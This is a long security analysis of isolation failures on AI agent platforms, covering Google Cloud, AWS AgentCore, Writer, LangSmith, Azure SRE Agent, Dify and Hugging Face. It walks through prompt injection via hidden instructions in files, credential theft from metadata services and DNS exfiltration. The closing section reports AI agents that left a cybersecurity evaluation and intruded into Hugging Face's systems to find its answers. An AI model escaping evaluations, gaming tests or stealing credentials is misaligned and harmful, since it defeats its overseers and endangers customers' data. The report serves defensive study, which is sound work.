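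Google also ties the credentials to a certificate belonging to the agent, so it rejects a token that an intruder copies and tries to use from another computer. Customers can switch this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it. Even with the protection on, hostile code inside the agent's own environment should be able to use the tokens, so the permissions attached to the identity matter just as much as before.

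Google Cloud warns that an agent which replaces a deleted one receives a new identity, even if its name and code are the same, so administrators must grant its permissions again. The old grants stay in the customer's access rules until someone removes them. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still labelled agent identity a preview feature, which may have made some companies reluctant to depend on it.

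### Dialogflow CX: from one agent to the others in a project

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants. Companies use it for customer support, banking and health care, so its conversations can contain payment details or medical information. In July 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw that let someone who could edit one chatbot take over other chatbots belonging to the same customer.

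The flaw involved Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own Python code to a conversation, for instance to check what a user typed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that Google ran this code in an environment it managed. Within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks shared that environment.

Before running a developer's code, Google's software combined it with internal code that let the developer's code access the conversation. One file in the shared environment controlled this process. The researchers found that a Code Block could overwrite the file, because Google had left it writable and ran the code under an account that could change it. After that, the researchers' version of the file handled every Code Block that any of the agents ran.

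They could then read each conversation's history, send it to their own server, and make a chatbot post messages that looked like its normal replies. An attacker could have used these messages to ask customers to re-enter their passwords on a company's genuine support page, where few people would be suspicious.

Here too, the hostile code did not have to leave its sandbox to reach the environment that the other agents used, because Google had drawn the boundary around the project instead of around each agent. An intruder could therefore get from one agent to the same customer's wider account. Varonis worked only in its own Google Cloud environment and does not claim to have reached another customer.

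The attack required permission to update one agent's playbooks, the workflows that contain Code Blocks. According to The Hacker News (2026), this restricts the likely attackers to malicious insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account. Agents without Code Blocks were not at risk. Google lets administrators grant the permission for a single agent, but the flaw defeated that precaution. A company could have given a contractor access to a minor chatbot and assumed that its banking chatbot was safe.

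Varonis found two further weaknesses. Code Blocks could contact any address on the internet, even when the customer had set up VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature meant to stop data leaving a protected group of services. The shared environment was outside that perimeter. Google's documentation for Agent Runtime, by contrast, says the same feature blocks all public internet access for its agents. A customer using both products could easily have assumed the perimeter protected both.

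Code Blocks could also reach the metadata service and obtain credentials for an account that Google managed. This resembles Unit 42's finding on Vertex AI, but the consequences were minor because the account had few permissions. Varonis sensibly argues that the code should not have been able to reach the metadata service at all, since Google might later have given the account more permissions.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson says the company has "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers do not need to take action. Varonis also knows of no attacks before the fix.

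This is limited reassurance, because an attack would have left little evidence. Google's logs for customers did not record the change to the file. An attacker could have restored the original Code Block afterwards, and the console would have looked normal while the altered file kept running. Varonis says it and Google both recommend checking past playbook updates for suspicious ones. That fits the spokesperson's statement if "no action" means customers have nothing to install, but a company that read only the statement might not have checked its updates.

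Google has not published enough detail to show whether each agent now has its own environment or whether agents still share one that they can no longer alter. Locking a shared environment would stop this attack, but the agents would still depend on the same isolation boundary.

Two other flaws in Dialogflow CX let people who could edit agents gain wider access. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one that let certain developers use the Dialogflow service agent's access token to extend their access from a single agent to the whole project. Google fixed it in February 2025. The other was a missing permission check when users imported playbooks. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), it could have let a user with specific roles take over a project. Google patched it in March 2026. The three flaws are a good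 reason to treat permission to edit an agent as permission to run code, and to give it to few people.

### Who should narrow the permissions

After Unit 42's study, Google advised Vertex AI customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. There is a reasonable case for leaving this to customers. Google cannot know which of a retailer's files a sales agent should read. A default identity with no access to data would also make some agents fail until an administrator set up permissions, which would frustrate developers trying out the service. Amazon likewise expects customers to choose the permissions of their agents' execution roles carefully.

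The researchers object to making broad access the default. Unit 42 calls it "a dangerous security flaw by design". Shparaga and Hasson describe service agents as "invisible" identities, which Google creates automatically and often grants project-wide permissions. Customers are unlikely to think of reviewing an account they did not create. None of the studies measured how many customers keep the default, but it applies to everyone who does not change it, including those who do not know they can.

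Customers who follow Google's advice may still end up with more access than they need. Google's setup guide says that a custom service account will probably need the predefined "Agent Platform User" role. Yet Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles "often contain more permissions than you need" and recommends that customers define their own. A custom account also does little to separate a customer's agents if they all share it, because each agent then has every permission that any of them needs.

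Customers could not fix some of the weaknesses themselves. They could not change the OAuth scopes on Agent Engine or what the service agent was allowed to read in Google's registries, and Dialogflow customers could not inspect the environment where their Code Blocks ran. Google Cloud makes Vertex AI customers responsible for monitoring their applications for security incidents. If it expects the same of Dialogflow customers, they would have had little chance of noticing an attack that its logs did not record. Matthew Radolec, an executive at Varonis, told Axios that Google had overlooked "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside.

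The critics have the better argument about the default. Google's own agent identity shows that an agent can start with access to little more than its models, logs and conversations, and receive further permissions when it needs them. Google has good reason to be cautious about changing the identity of agents already in use, because that could break those that rely on the service agent's access, but this doesn't justify giving new agents the broader identity. Customers can see which identity each of their agents uses on the Deployments page of Google's console, and any agent still listed under the default service agent is worth reviewing.

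## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, 2025 and 2026: credentials inside a one-session virtual machine

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gives every session its own small virtual machine, a stronger barrier than the shared-kernel containers that Wiz tested in 2024. It also supplies credentials inside that machine, which agents often need for their work. In 2025 and 2026, researchers from Sonrai Security, Unit 42 and BeyondTrust examined what hostile code could do with those credentials. None reported breaking out of the virtual machine, which was unnecessary if the role behind the credentials was badly chosen.

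### How AgentCore runs a session

The two parts of AgentCore that matter most here are *Runtime*, which hosts the agent, and the *Code Interpreter*, a tool that agents use to run the code they write. Unit 42 explains that both run in microVMs. These use Firecracker, the technology behind AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand.

When a customer attaches an execution role, the metadata service inside the microVM supplies the role's temporary credentials. Code running in the microVM can use them to read files from S3, Amazon's storage service.

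The customer also chooses how much of the network the Code Interpreter can reach. AWS's *Resource management* lists three modes. Public mode allows access to the internet. VPC mode connects the tool to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls within AWS. Sandbox mode allows limited access to AWS services, of which the page lists only S3. The name is confusing because the Code Interpreter confines code to a microVM in all three modes.

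According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the metadata service supplies the role's credentials in every network mode.

### Acting with a tool's role

A Code Interpreter is a separate resource in the customer's account, so a person with the right permission can call it without going through an agent. In Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, from 2025, the researcher Nigel Sood began with permission to open a Code Interpreter session and run code in it. AWS's built-in interpreter has no role, but customers can create their own interpreter and attach a role to it. When Sood called an interpreter that had a role, his code ran with that role.

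He could therefore do anything the role allowed, even if his own account did not allow it. Suppose a retailer's junior developer has no access to payroll files but can use an interpreter whose role can read them. The developer can get the files by submitting a script that reads them. This is the confused deputy problem that XM Cyber's researchers found on Vertex AI, with a code-running tool as the deputy.

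Two gaps made such misuse harder to prevent or notice. Customers could not attach a list of permitted callers to an interpreter, so they had to review the permissions of every identity in the account or use organisation-wide rules that an ordinary developer cannot set. AWS did not log calls to interpreters unless the customer turned on an extra type of logging and paid to store the records. Sood called the result "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption".

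Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* starts from the same permission but uses an interpreter in sandbox mode. Code in this mode could use S3 but could not connect to many other AWS services, so a customer might have thought it harmless to attach a role with permission to use them. Sood read the role's credentials from the metadata service and used them on his own computer, where the network restriction did not apply. An AWS filter rejected code containing the metadata service's address, but he evaded it easily.

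This kind of theft is hard to trace because AWS's logs record whatever the thief does under the interpreter's role. When the thief reads a file, it can look like the agent's normal work.

### Name lookups and the way out of sandbox mode

Sood was the caller, so he received the output of his scripts directly. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document does not, and needs another way to get data out. Sandbox mode was supposed to prevent data from leaving. AWS originally described it as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

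In research published in April 2026, Unit 42 ran code in an interpreter in sandbox mode, as any agent using the tool can. The code could still look up the names of outside websites through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. If the local name server does not have the address, it forwards the query until it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owns a name can therefore receive a secret in the query and send instructions back in the response, although the sandbox never connects to the attacker's server. Unit 42 sent a test word to its own name server in this way.

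Researchers at BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells software for controlling privileged access, began with a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions, which a chatbot passed to the Code Interpreter. They used name lookups as a two-way channel, opened a command shell inside the microVM and used the interpreter's role to copy customer records, access keys and revenue figures out of S3. The files were invented and stored in the researchers' own account.

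BeyondTrust had reported the leak on 1 September 2025, eleven weeks before Unit 42. AWS released a fix on 1 November but withdrew it "due to other factors". In December it told BeyondTrust that it would change its description of sandbox mode instead, and recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode needed name lookups to use S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak on 15 April.

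The withdrawn fix suggests that closing the leak was harder than it looks. But for more than seven months after the first report, customers used a mode that lacked the isolation AWS had originally advertised. Unit 42 argues that customers who trusted the description often gave sandbox-mode interpreters more powerful roles than they would have given interpreters with internet access. It offers no figures, but careful customers would probably have done this.

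On 26 April, Mariusz Gebala, a cloud engineer who maintains a tool for auditing AWS accounts, ran the same network tests in all three modes. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports the following results from one AWS region.

| Network mode | Could code look up outside names? | What could it connect to? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The internet and AWS services |
| Sandbox | No | S3 |
| VPC, with no route to the internet | Yes | AgentCore, through a private connection |
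| The same VPC with a filter on name lookups | No | AgentCore, through a private connection |

The VPC result surprised Gebala, who had expected this mode to be the most isolated. AWS's name server in a private network resolves outside domain names even if the network has no route to the internet. He closed the leak by adding AWS's DNS Firewall and allowing only Amazon's own names. He did not run a name server to confirm that data could escape, but Unit 42 and BeyondTrust had already shown that successful lookups can carry data out. A customer who moved to VPC mode, as AWS advised, without adding this filter could therefore have kept the same weakness.

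Gebala thinks AWS had repaired sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April. BeyondTrust's date of 15 April is more reliable, because the company was in contact with AWS about the repair. Gebala's results fit either date.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that AWS closed the name-lookup leak but shows that code in sandbox mode can still exchange messages with an attacker through an S3 bucket. The code can reach buckets in other companies' accounts without a role if the owners have made the buckets public or issued a link that grants access. Sood again obtained a command shell, starting from a malicious file given to a web application.

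He does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS designed sandbox mode to use S3 and cannot know which buckets each customer needs. He recommends VPC mode with a rule that limits access to named buckets. Gebala's filter allows lookups of Amazon's names, so it would not be enough by itself if the customer also gave the private network unrestricted access to S3.

### The starter toolkit's default role

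What an attacker can do with a stolen role depends on its permissions, and AWS's own starter toolkit created a role with very broad ones. The toolkit is a command-line program that sets up an agent, its memory store, its container image and its execution role. Unit 42 started with an agent deployed with the toolkit and examined what an attacker could do after taking it over.

The role's permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the customer's account. An attacker with the role could read and alter the agents' memories, download their container images, run code in any Code Interpreter and call the other agents. Unit 42 named this combination of permissions "Agent God Mode". Reading another agent's memory also required the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess, but the researchers found it in a file in that agent's container image.

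BeyondTrust adds that the toolkit's documented default role could read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to its DynamoDB database tables and stored secrets. The role was also easy to attach to the wrong tool, because Runtime, the Code Interpreter and AgentCore's gateway can all use the same roles. A Code Interpreter running a model's scripts almost never needs to fetch a password from the secret store, though a gateway may.

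The toolkit therefore had the same problem as Google's broad default identity, except that the customer owned the role and could edit it. AWS told Unit 42 that roles the toolkit created automatically "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. Customers who had already deployed an agent would have had to notice the warning and replace the role themselves.

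### Other ways into the microVM

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* applies Sonrai's idea to the rest of the platform. The attacker starts with an AWS identity whose only permission is to run commands in a Runtime session. These commands run as root inside the agent's microVM. They bypass the model, so safety filters on its input and output don't stop them. BeyondTrust's researchers used this access to obtain the agent's role credentials.

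The same permission worked on AgentCore's managed harness, which is built on Runtime. The researchers also reached credentials through AgentCore's browser tool, using that tool's own permissions. Agents that identify their callers by web tokens instead of AWS identities rejected the commands.

An attacker who can only use existing agents is limited to those agents' roles. One who can also create agents and assign roles to them can choose the most powerful role that AgentCore can use. BeyondTrust therefore advises customers to check who holds both kinds of permission. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes permission to run commands, so a customer may have granted it unintentionally.

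Another BeyondTrust finding required no AWS permissions beyond the application's own. AWS provides a Python library with a function that installs packages in the Code Interpreter. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that the researcher Sergio Garcia could make the function run commands by giving it a specially written package name. An attacker could supply such a name through any application that accepted package names from a user or a model. If the interpreter had a role, the commands could obtain the role's credentials.

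AWS improved its check on package names, but Garcia found a way around it. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced a second fix in July, which customers had to install themselves because the library is part of their own software. Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst, told Smith that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do". That is accurate, but a customer whose interpreter had the starter toolkit's role would still have been at risk.

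### The same session under two roles

Suppose an employee of the retailer uploads a supplier's price list and asks the sales agent to compare it with last month's sales. The list contains a hidden instruction, and the model writes a script that carries it out. The script runs in a Code Interpreter in sandbox mode.

In one version of this example, the interpreter's role can read and write files only in the S3 folder that holds the sales figures. AWS's guidance on credentials includes a similar policy, limited to one bucket. In the other version, a developer has attached the starter toolkit's role. The microVM, the network mode and the hostile script are the same in both versions.

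| Level of reach | Role limited to the sales folder | Starter toolkit's role |
|---|---|---|
| The session | The price list, the session's other files and the role's credentials | The same |
| The same customer's wider account | The sales figures | Every bucket, database table and stored secret; every agent's memory and container image; other agents and Code Interpreters, which have roles of their own |
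| Other customers | None of the studies found a route | None of the studies found a route to another AWS customer |
| The provider's own systems | Permission to write to one location in an AWS log bucket | The same |

Even with this narrow role, the script can send the sales figures to an attacker's bucket. It can also falsify them, because the role can write to the folder, and the agent might then give the retailer wrong answers for months. A role that could only read the folder would prevent the falsification.

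With the broad role, the attacker can reach payroll files and customer records unrelated to the question. The network mode also offers less protection, because the script only needs to send out the credentials, which are a few lines of text. The attacker can then use them from another computer to reach services that sandbox mode blocks. If the secret store contains the password for the retailer's payment provider, the damage can spread beyond AWS.

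Unit 42 found that code in the microVM could obtain a link for writing service logs to an AWS-owned bucket, and that an error message revealed the identity of an internal AWS account. AWS said that this was expected and that the link worked only for its intended purpose. The researchers also found that they could not write elsewhere in the bucket.

### Did any finding cross from one AWS customer to another?

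No published finding shows one AWS customer reaching another's data through AgentCore. Unit 42's statement that an agent could compromise "every other" agent refers only to agents in the same AWS account. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a flaw in a developer tool that let a user insert code into another user's agent project, but the attacker had to belong to the same account. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes another flaw that let callers operate a harness's tools without going through the model, but only the tools configured on that harness. AWS fixed the second flaw on its own servers by 31 July.

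AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) comes closest to an exception. Older versions of the starter toolkit did not verify who owned an S3 bucket used to build an agent. AWS says a remote attacker might have been able to insert code during the build, which would then have run in Runtime. NIST's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), the US vulnerability database entry, classifies the flaw as unverified ownership combined with predictable identifiers. This suggests that an outsider could have guessed a bucket's name, created the bucket first and waited for a customer's toolkit to use it.

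Such an attack would have crossed from one AWS customer to another through a developer's tool, not by breaking the isolation between two microVMs. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.1.13 and does not report that anyone exploited it.

This record is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of the microVMs' strength because the researchers concentrated on roles, networks and the tools around the sandbox. None of them describes a sustained attempt to break Firecracker and reach the host machine. BeyondTrust praises AWS for using full virtual machines and says that some competitors' isolation is weaker, but it bases this on the design rather than on a test.

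One AWS account can also hold data from many businesses. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software company that runs one agent in its AWS account for two tenants, a retailer and a health care company. If the software company used the starter toolkit's role, a hostile script in the retailer's session might be able to read the health care company's conversations. That would be a breach between tenants, but to AWS it would look like activity within one customer's account.

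In October 2026, AWS announced in its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that sessions sharing a role can each be restricted to their own data, which gives such companies a better way to separate their tenants. Previously, this restriction required a separate role for each session. The feature works only on the newer version of Runtime, and the company has to write the policy that applies it.

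### AWS's answer and its critics

AWS told Sonrai Security that access to the metadata service from inside a session was expected behaviour, and that customers were responsible for giving roles suitable permissions. In response to the report, AWS published its page on credentials management, where it advises that a role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the tool. Following this rule would remove the problem Sood found, because a caller would gain no privileges by using the role's credentials. The rule is harder to follow when many people share a tool, because the role can then have no more privileges than the person with the least access.

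AWS's position on the credentials themselves is reasonable, because AgentCore supplies them the same way AWS's ordinary virtual servers do. BeyondTrust largely agrees. It says that if customers keep their roles narrow, an intruder "steals nothing the role couldn't already do". It also advises customers to create interpreters and browsers without a role when the work doesn't require one. Runtime and the harness always need a role.

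The critics are more persuasive about what AWS told its customers and what it gave them by default. Sonrai Security objects that AgentCore "still exposes privilege by design", and that sandbox mode is no safer than public mode against people who call an interpreter directly. Customers cannot judge well how much power to give a role if the documentation wrongly says that nothing can leave the sandbox. AWS's filter on the metadata address may also have led them to think that code could not reach the credentials. Customers who let the toolkit choose their permissions got a role that AWS itself considered unfit for production.

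AWS has changed several of these things. According to Unit 42, agents deployed since 14 February 2026 can use only the version of the metadata service that requires a handshake. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that lets customers apply the same requirement to older agents. As on AWS's other machines, the handshake helps against requests relayed from outside but not against code inside the microVM.

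Customers can now also attach access rules to an agent in Runtime, much like what Sonrai had asked for. AWS describes these rules for Runtime and its endpoints but not for Code Interpreters, which Sonrai had complained about. In November 2026, AWS added organisation-wide limits that cover a company's AgentCore resources in general.

AWS added interactive command shells, which give users another way to run commands inside a session, to Runtime in June 2026 and to the harness in September. The shells are useful to developers, and AWS evidently regards this kind of access as a normal feature. Customers who followed BeyondTrust's advice to restrict who can run single commands should also check who can open a shell.

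## Writer and LangSmith, 2026: reaching another customer without leaving the sandbox

None of the AgentCore studies found hostile code crossing from one AWS customer's microVM to another's. In 2026, however, researchers found ways to reach other customers on two smaller platforms, Writer and LangSmith, without a sandbox escape. On both, an attacker could act as another customer's user, with that user's access.

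### Writer: a visitor's session inside a stranger's agent

Businesses use Writer to build AI agents. An agent's builder can share a link to a live preview so others can try it. The preview runs in a sandbox, and the builder controls the code that runs there.

Anyone who opens the link while signed in to Writer has a *session cookie*, a token that a website gives the browser after login. The browser sends it back with later requests so that the user doesn't have to enter a password each time. The website generally treats anyone who presents the token as the user, so a thief with a copy can use the account without the password.

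In *Industry Updates*, the newsletter openmatter traces the flaw to the preview feature, which forwarded the visitor's cookie into the sandbox, where the builder's code could read it. An attacker therefore only had to build an agent, send someone the link and wait for a click.

The attacker and the victim could belong to different organisations. The attacker built the agent in their own account, where they could choose its code. When the victim visited the agent, the sandbox received the victim's cookie, which was valid in the victim's organisation. Even perfect separation of the two organisations' data would not have helped, because the attacker could use the cookie to sign in to the victim's organisation.

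According to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security*, an attacker could use the victim's account to read private chats and documents, and to reach agents' settings, private models, the connectors that link Writer to a company's other software, and credentials for language models. With those credentials, the attacker might be able to run models at the company's expense.

An attacker could also gain administrative control, but only if the person who clicked the link had a role that allowed it. Sand Security, whose researchers found the flaw, said an outsider could take over any organisation on Writer, but a link clicked by an ordinary employee would have exposed only what that employee could see, which might still include confidential documents.

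The attacker did not escape the sandbox. Egress control would probably not have prevented the theft, because the attacker owned the agent and could have collected the token from inside their own account.

Writer fixed the flaw by withholding the cookie and moving previews to an isolated origin, openmatter reports. An *origin* is the combination of a web address's domain, connection type and port, and browsers stop a page from one origin reading pages from another. Withholding the cookie keeps it out of the sandbox, and the separate origin restricts any code that the preview runs in the visitor's browser. If previews had stayed under Writer's own address, that code might have been able to make requests as the visitor without seeing the cookie.

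These changes prevent new thefts but would not cancel sessions or replace model credentials that had already been stolen. A company that found signs of misuse would have to take those steps as well.

### LangSmith Agent Builder: running an agent as someone else

LangSmith is LangChain's platform for building and running agents. Its Agent Builder, since renamed LangSmith Fleet, lets people create agents without writing code. *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*, by the security researcher 0xn3va, gives the example of an agent that starts at eight every morning, reads its owner's Google Calendar and sends a plan for the day to Slack.

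Every agent a customer created was the same general-purpose agent with different settings. LangChain ran this agent for all customers and kept the instructions, tool lists and long-term memories in a shared database. It separated customers mainly by recording who owned each agent and conversation and checking those records in code.

When a user started an agent, the server verified the user's identity and wrote it into a record of the run. A separate process then read the record and ran the agent as the user named in it. This process relied on the record for the user's identity, so anyone who could change the name could run an agent as someone else.

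The researcher found four weaknesses that together made this possible.

| Part of the platform | What it failed to do | What an attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of run records | Reject fields that users had no reason to send | A way to store their own data beside the server's |
| Storage of run records | Preserve the server's entries when it cleaned up the data | A run that named the victim as its user |
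| Renewal of access keys | Verify the signature on the old key | A genuine new key in the victim's name |
| Ownership checks | Stop users from changing the owner's name | An agent that appeared to belong to the victim |

If a user supplied a false identity in the ordinary way, LangChain's server replaced it with the real one. But the server stored its own entry in the same record as the user's data, and the later clean-up allowed the user's version to override the server's.

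The ownership check also stopped the researcher's first attempt. The agent was running as the victim, who had no right to the attacker's agent, so it could not load its own tools. The researcher got past the check after finding that an agent's owner could name someone else as the new owner. The platform checked that the person making the change owned the agent, but did not check the change itself.

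To test the attack, 0xn3va connected Slack to a test victim account, then ran an agent from the attacker's account and retrieved messages from the victim's Slack. The test proves the attack only for Slack, but the researcher's conclusion that it also worked for Gmail, Google Calendar and GitHub is well founded, because the same key gave access to every service a user had connected through LangSmith's standard tools.

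The attacker had to know the victim's user ID and tenant ID, which made attacks on random strangers unlikely. But people don't usually guard these IDs as carefully as passwords, and a former colleague or contractor might have seen them. Unlike in the Writer attack, the victim did not have to click anything.

The researcher reported the flaws on 6 February 2026, and LangChain fixed them within hours. It paid a bounty a month later and confirmed that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting them. That statement is probably more reassuring than similar ones from Replicate and Google, because the attack created a run record in LangChain's own database. Investigators could have searched those records for runs whose credentials did not match the named user, although the researcher does not say how LangChain looked for abuse.

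### Connected accounts

LangSmith tied these connections to the user's account instead of to individual agents. The scheduling agent needed only a calendar and a chat service, but an attacker who impersonated its owner could also use an email account or code repository that the owner had connected for some other purpose. 0xn3va criticises this design for giving a compromised component far more access than it needed.

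Connected accounts let an attacker reach systems that the agent platform does not run. Someone who can read a person's email can often reset that person's passwords elsewhere. The mail or chat company may notice nothing unusual, because the requests come from a service the user has authorised. Even a quick fix to LangChain's software would not recover messages that an attacker had already copied.

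Some of these connections could also last until the user removed them, because LangSmith could keep generating new access tokens for services connected through OAuth, a standard way to let one service act for a user at another. Users can reduce the danger by removing connections they no longer need and granting read-only access where a service allows it. A platform can do more by requiring approval for each agent's use of each account.

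Keeping secrets outside the sandbox makes them harder to steal, but an attacker can still use them. In LangSmith, a separate tool server already obtained the Slack token, so the agent didn't need to hold it. The server still used the token for anyone who presented a valid key in the owner's name, and the flaws let an attacker obtain such a key.

### Accepting an identity without checking it

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft service that helps companies run their cloud systems, had a related fault in 2026. It checked that a caller's login token was genuine but not which organisation the caller belonged to, according to daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations*. Anyone with a valid account in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, could therefore watch other organisations' agents at work without leaving a trace on the victim's side. The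 live feed included users' prompts, the agent's reasoning, the full text of its commands, and credentials.

The other platform was Dify, where the security company Zafran found several flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people who had not logged in could reach an internal service and trigger cross-tenant calls. The flaws also exposed previews of documents that other tenants had uploaded. Within a tenant, a user could obtain a colleague's file by supplying its identifier.

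| Platform | What it accepted | What it failed to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | A genuine session token | That the sender was the person who had logged in |
| LangSmith | The user named in a run record | That the name came from its own server |
| Azure SRE Agent | A genuine login token | That the caller belonged to the organisation using the agent |
| Dify | A file's identifier | That the caller had a right to the file |

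LangSmith is the clearest example of a control plane acting on an identity supplied in the request instead of using only the one its server had verified. Writer's mistake was to give a genuine token to someone who should not have had it, so the two cases need different fixes.

### From the browser to the run record

When an employee of the retailer previews an agent that a supplier built on the same platform, the platform should load the preview from a separate web domain where it hosts nothing of its own. The browser will then not send the platform's cookie to the preview, and the supplier's code cannot read the retailer's pages. A subdomain of the main site may not be enough, because a website can set cookies that browsers also send to its subdomains.

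If the preview still needs to identify the visitor, the platform can issue a short-lived token with an *audience*, the only service that should accept it. If the supplier's code copies this token, it gets access only to the preview, which the supplier already controls. This works only if every other service checks the audience and rejects the token.

Checking a token's audience might not have prevented the Azure flaw, because a token can be intended for the right service and still come from the wrong customer. The server also has to work out the caller's tenant from the verified token and attach it to the request. If the request contains its own tenant or owner field, the server should reject it.

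LangSmith's experience shows that the server must also protect an identity after verifying it. A platform can store that identity separately from anything the customer supplies, so that a fault in processing the customer's data cannot alter it. The platform can also check the identity again before the agent starts, especially if the job has waited in a queue. Changing an agent's owner should require a separate permission and preferably the new owner's consent.

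### Checking permission when an agent retrieves a document

A platform can give an agent the wrong documents even when the right tenant is attached to the request. Many agents use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. The search often compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. If several tenants share a collection, the best match for one tenant's question may be another tenant's confidential document.

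Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. Both work at Red Hat, an open-source software company. For a user *u* who asks a question *q* of a shared collection *D*, they define secure retrieval as returning only these documents:

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here θ is the minimum relevance score, and *P* is the policy that decides whether the user may see the document. An ordinary search applies only the first condition.

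To apply the second, the platform labels each document with its owner when it enters the collection. During a search, the platform compares the label with the user's verified identity and withholds anything the user isn't allowed to see. It has to do this before building the prompt, because the model may repeat any text it receives. Tenants can then share one model, which is much cheaper than running one for each.

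Arceo and Narsing tested this in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. They created three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They compared searches with and without the permission check, with the agent's loop running either on the user's side or on the server. For each of the four combinations, they made 300 attempts to obtain another tenant's documents, such as a finance user asking for engineering material.

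Without the check, 98% to 100% of these attempts returned at least one passage belonging to another tenant, and with it, none did. The researchers also made 90 attempts using prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or pretending to be someone with more authority. Without the check, 72 succeeded when the loop ran on the user's side and 56 when it ran on the server. With the check, all 90 failed because the search never returned the forbidden documents to the model.

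The near-total leakage does not indicate how often real platforms leak, because the collection had no barriers and the researchers deliberately asked for other tenants' material. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, 52% of unchecked searches leaked. Still, the results show that ranking by relevance alone provides little protection, even when tenants work in different fields.

The evidence that the check works is convincing for this setup, although 300 short documents and a simulated login system are a modest test. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while a commercial model took three to seven seconds to respond.

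The check worked equally well with the loop on the user's side, but an attacker who controls that software can skip the check. The researchers therefore recommend running the loop on the server, although this added about three seconds to each request and roughly halved the number of requests the server handled under heavy load.

The timing of the check also affects the quality of the answers. Some databases can only search the whole collection first and then remove what the user isn't allowed to see. This is safe, but in a large collection other tenants' documents can fill the top results, leaving few or none after the removal. The researchers found that the share of relevant material appearing in the top five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the tenant filter during the search, which avoids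 this problem. Otherwise, an operator whose agent suddenly can't answer questions might be tempted to switch the check off.

Conversations and memories need the same protection, because they may contain passages the agent retrieved earlier. Suppose the retailer's agent quotes a payroll file to a manager, and a colleague without access to payroll later continues the conversation. A check on new searches will not remove the old quotation. Arceo and Narsing propose storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking permission again at every turn. They also want tools to act with the user's permissions, which would avoid the confused deputy problem seen on Vertex AI and AgentCore. Their experiments focus on document retrieval, so they provide little evidence about how well these measures work.

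The guarantee also depends on the login system assigning each token to the right tenant and on nobody being able to alter a document's ownership label. The LangSmith flaws broke the equivalent conditions there by letting an attacker change both the user named in a run and the owner of an agent. A permission check that relied on that false identity would have treated the attacker as the victim and released the victim's documents.

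## Hugging Face, July 2026: from one worker to several clusters

In most published cases, researchers stopped once they had shown how far hostile code could get. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was real, and it has the fullest public record of any attack on a shared AI platform. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which had left an internal cybersecurity evaluation and were looking for its answers.

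Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through Hugging Face's timeline step by step. Delinea sells software for controlling credentials, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as a credentials problem. A later technical report from OpenAI describes the attack from the agents' side.

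Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, dating from 9 to 13 July. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, sorts them into about 6,280 "clusters", meaning groups of actions, not Kubernetes clusters. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems that day and that the company cut off their access on 13 July.

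Most of the actions failed. Delinea calculates that only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, were in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

### The worker that opened users' datasets

Hugging Face's website can show the first rows of an uploaded dataset. A *worker*, a program running in a pod on a production cluster, reads the dataset's configuration, opens the data and returns the rows. Anyone who can upload a dataset can therefore give a worker something to process. The agents had found working access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, but an ordinary account should have been enough for this step.

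The agents uploaded a dataset whose configuration listed files on the worker's disk as its data. The worker opened those files and returned their contents, including its source code and its settings, which contained Amazon keys and a permanent password for an internal database.

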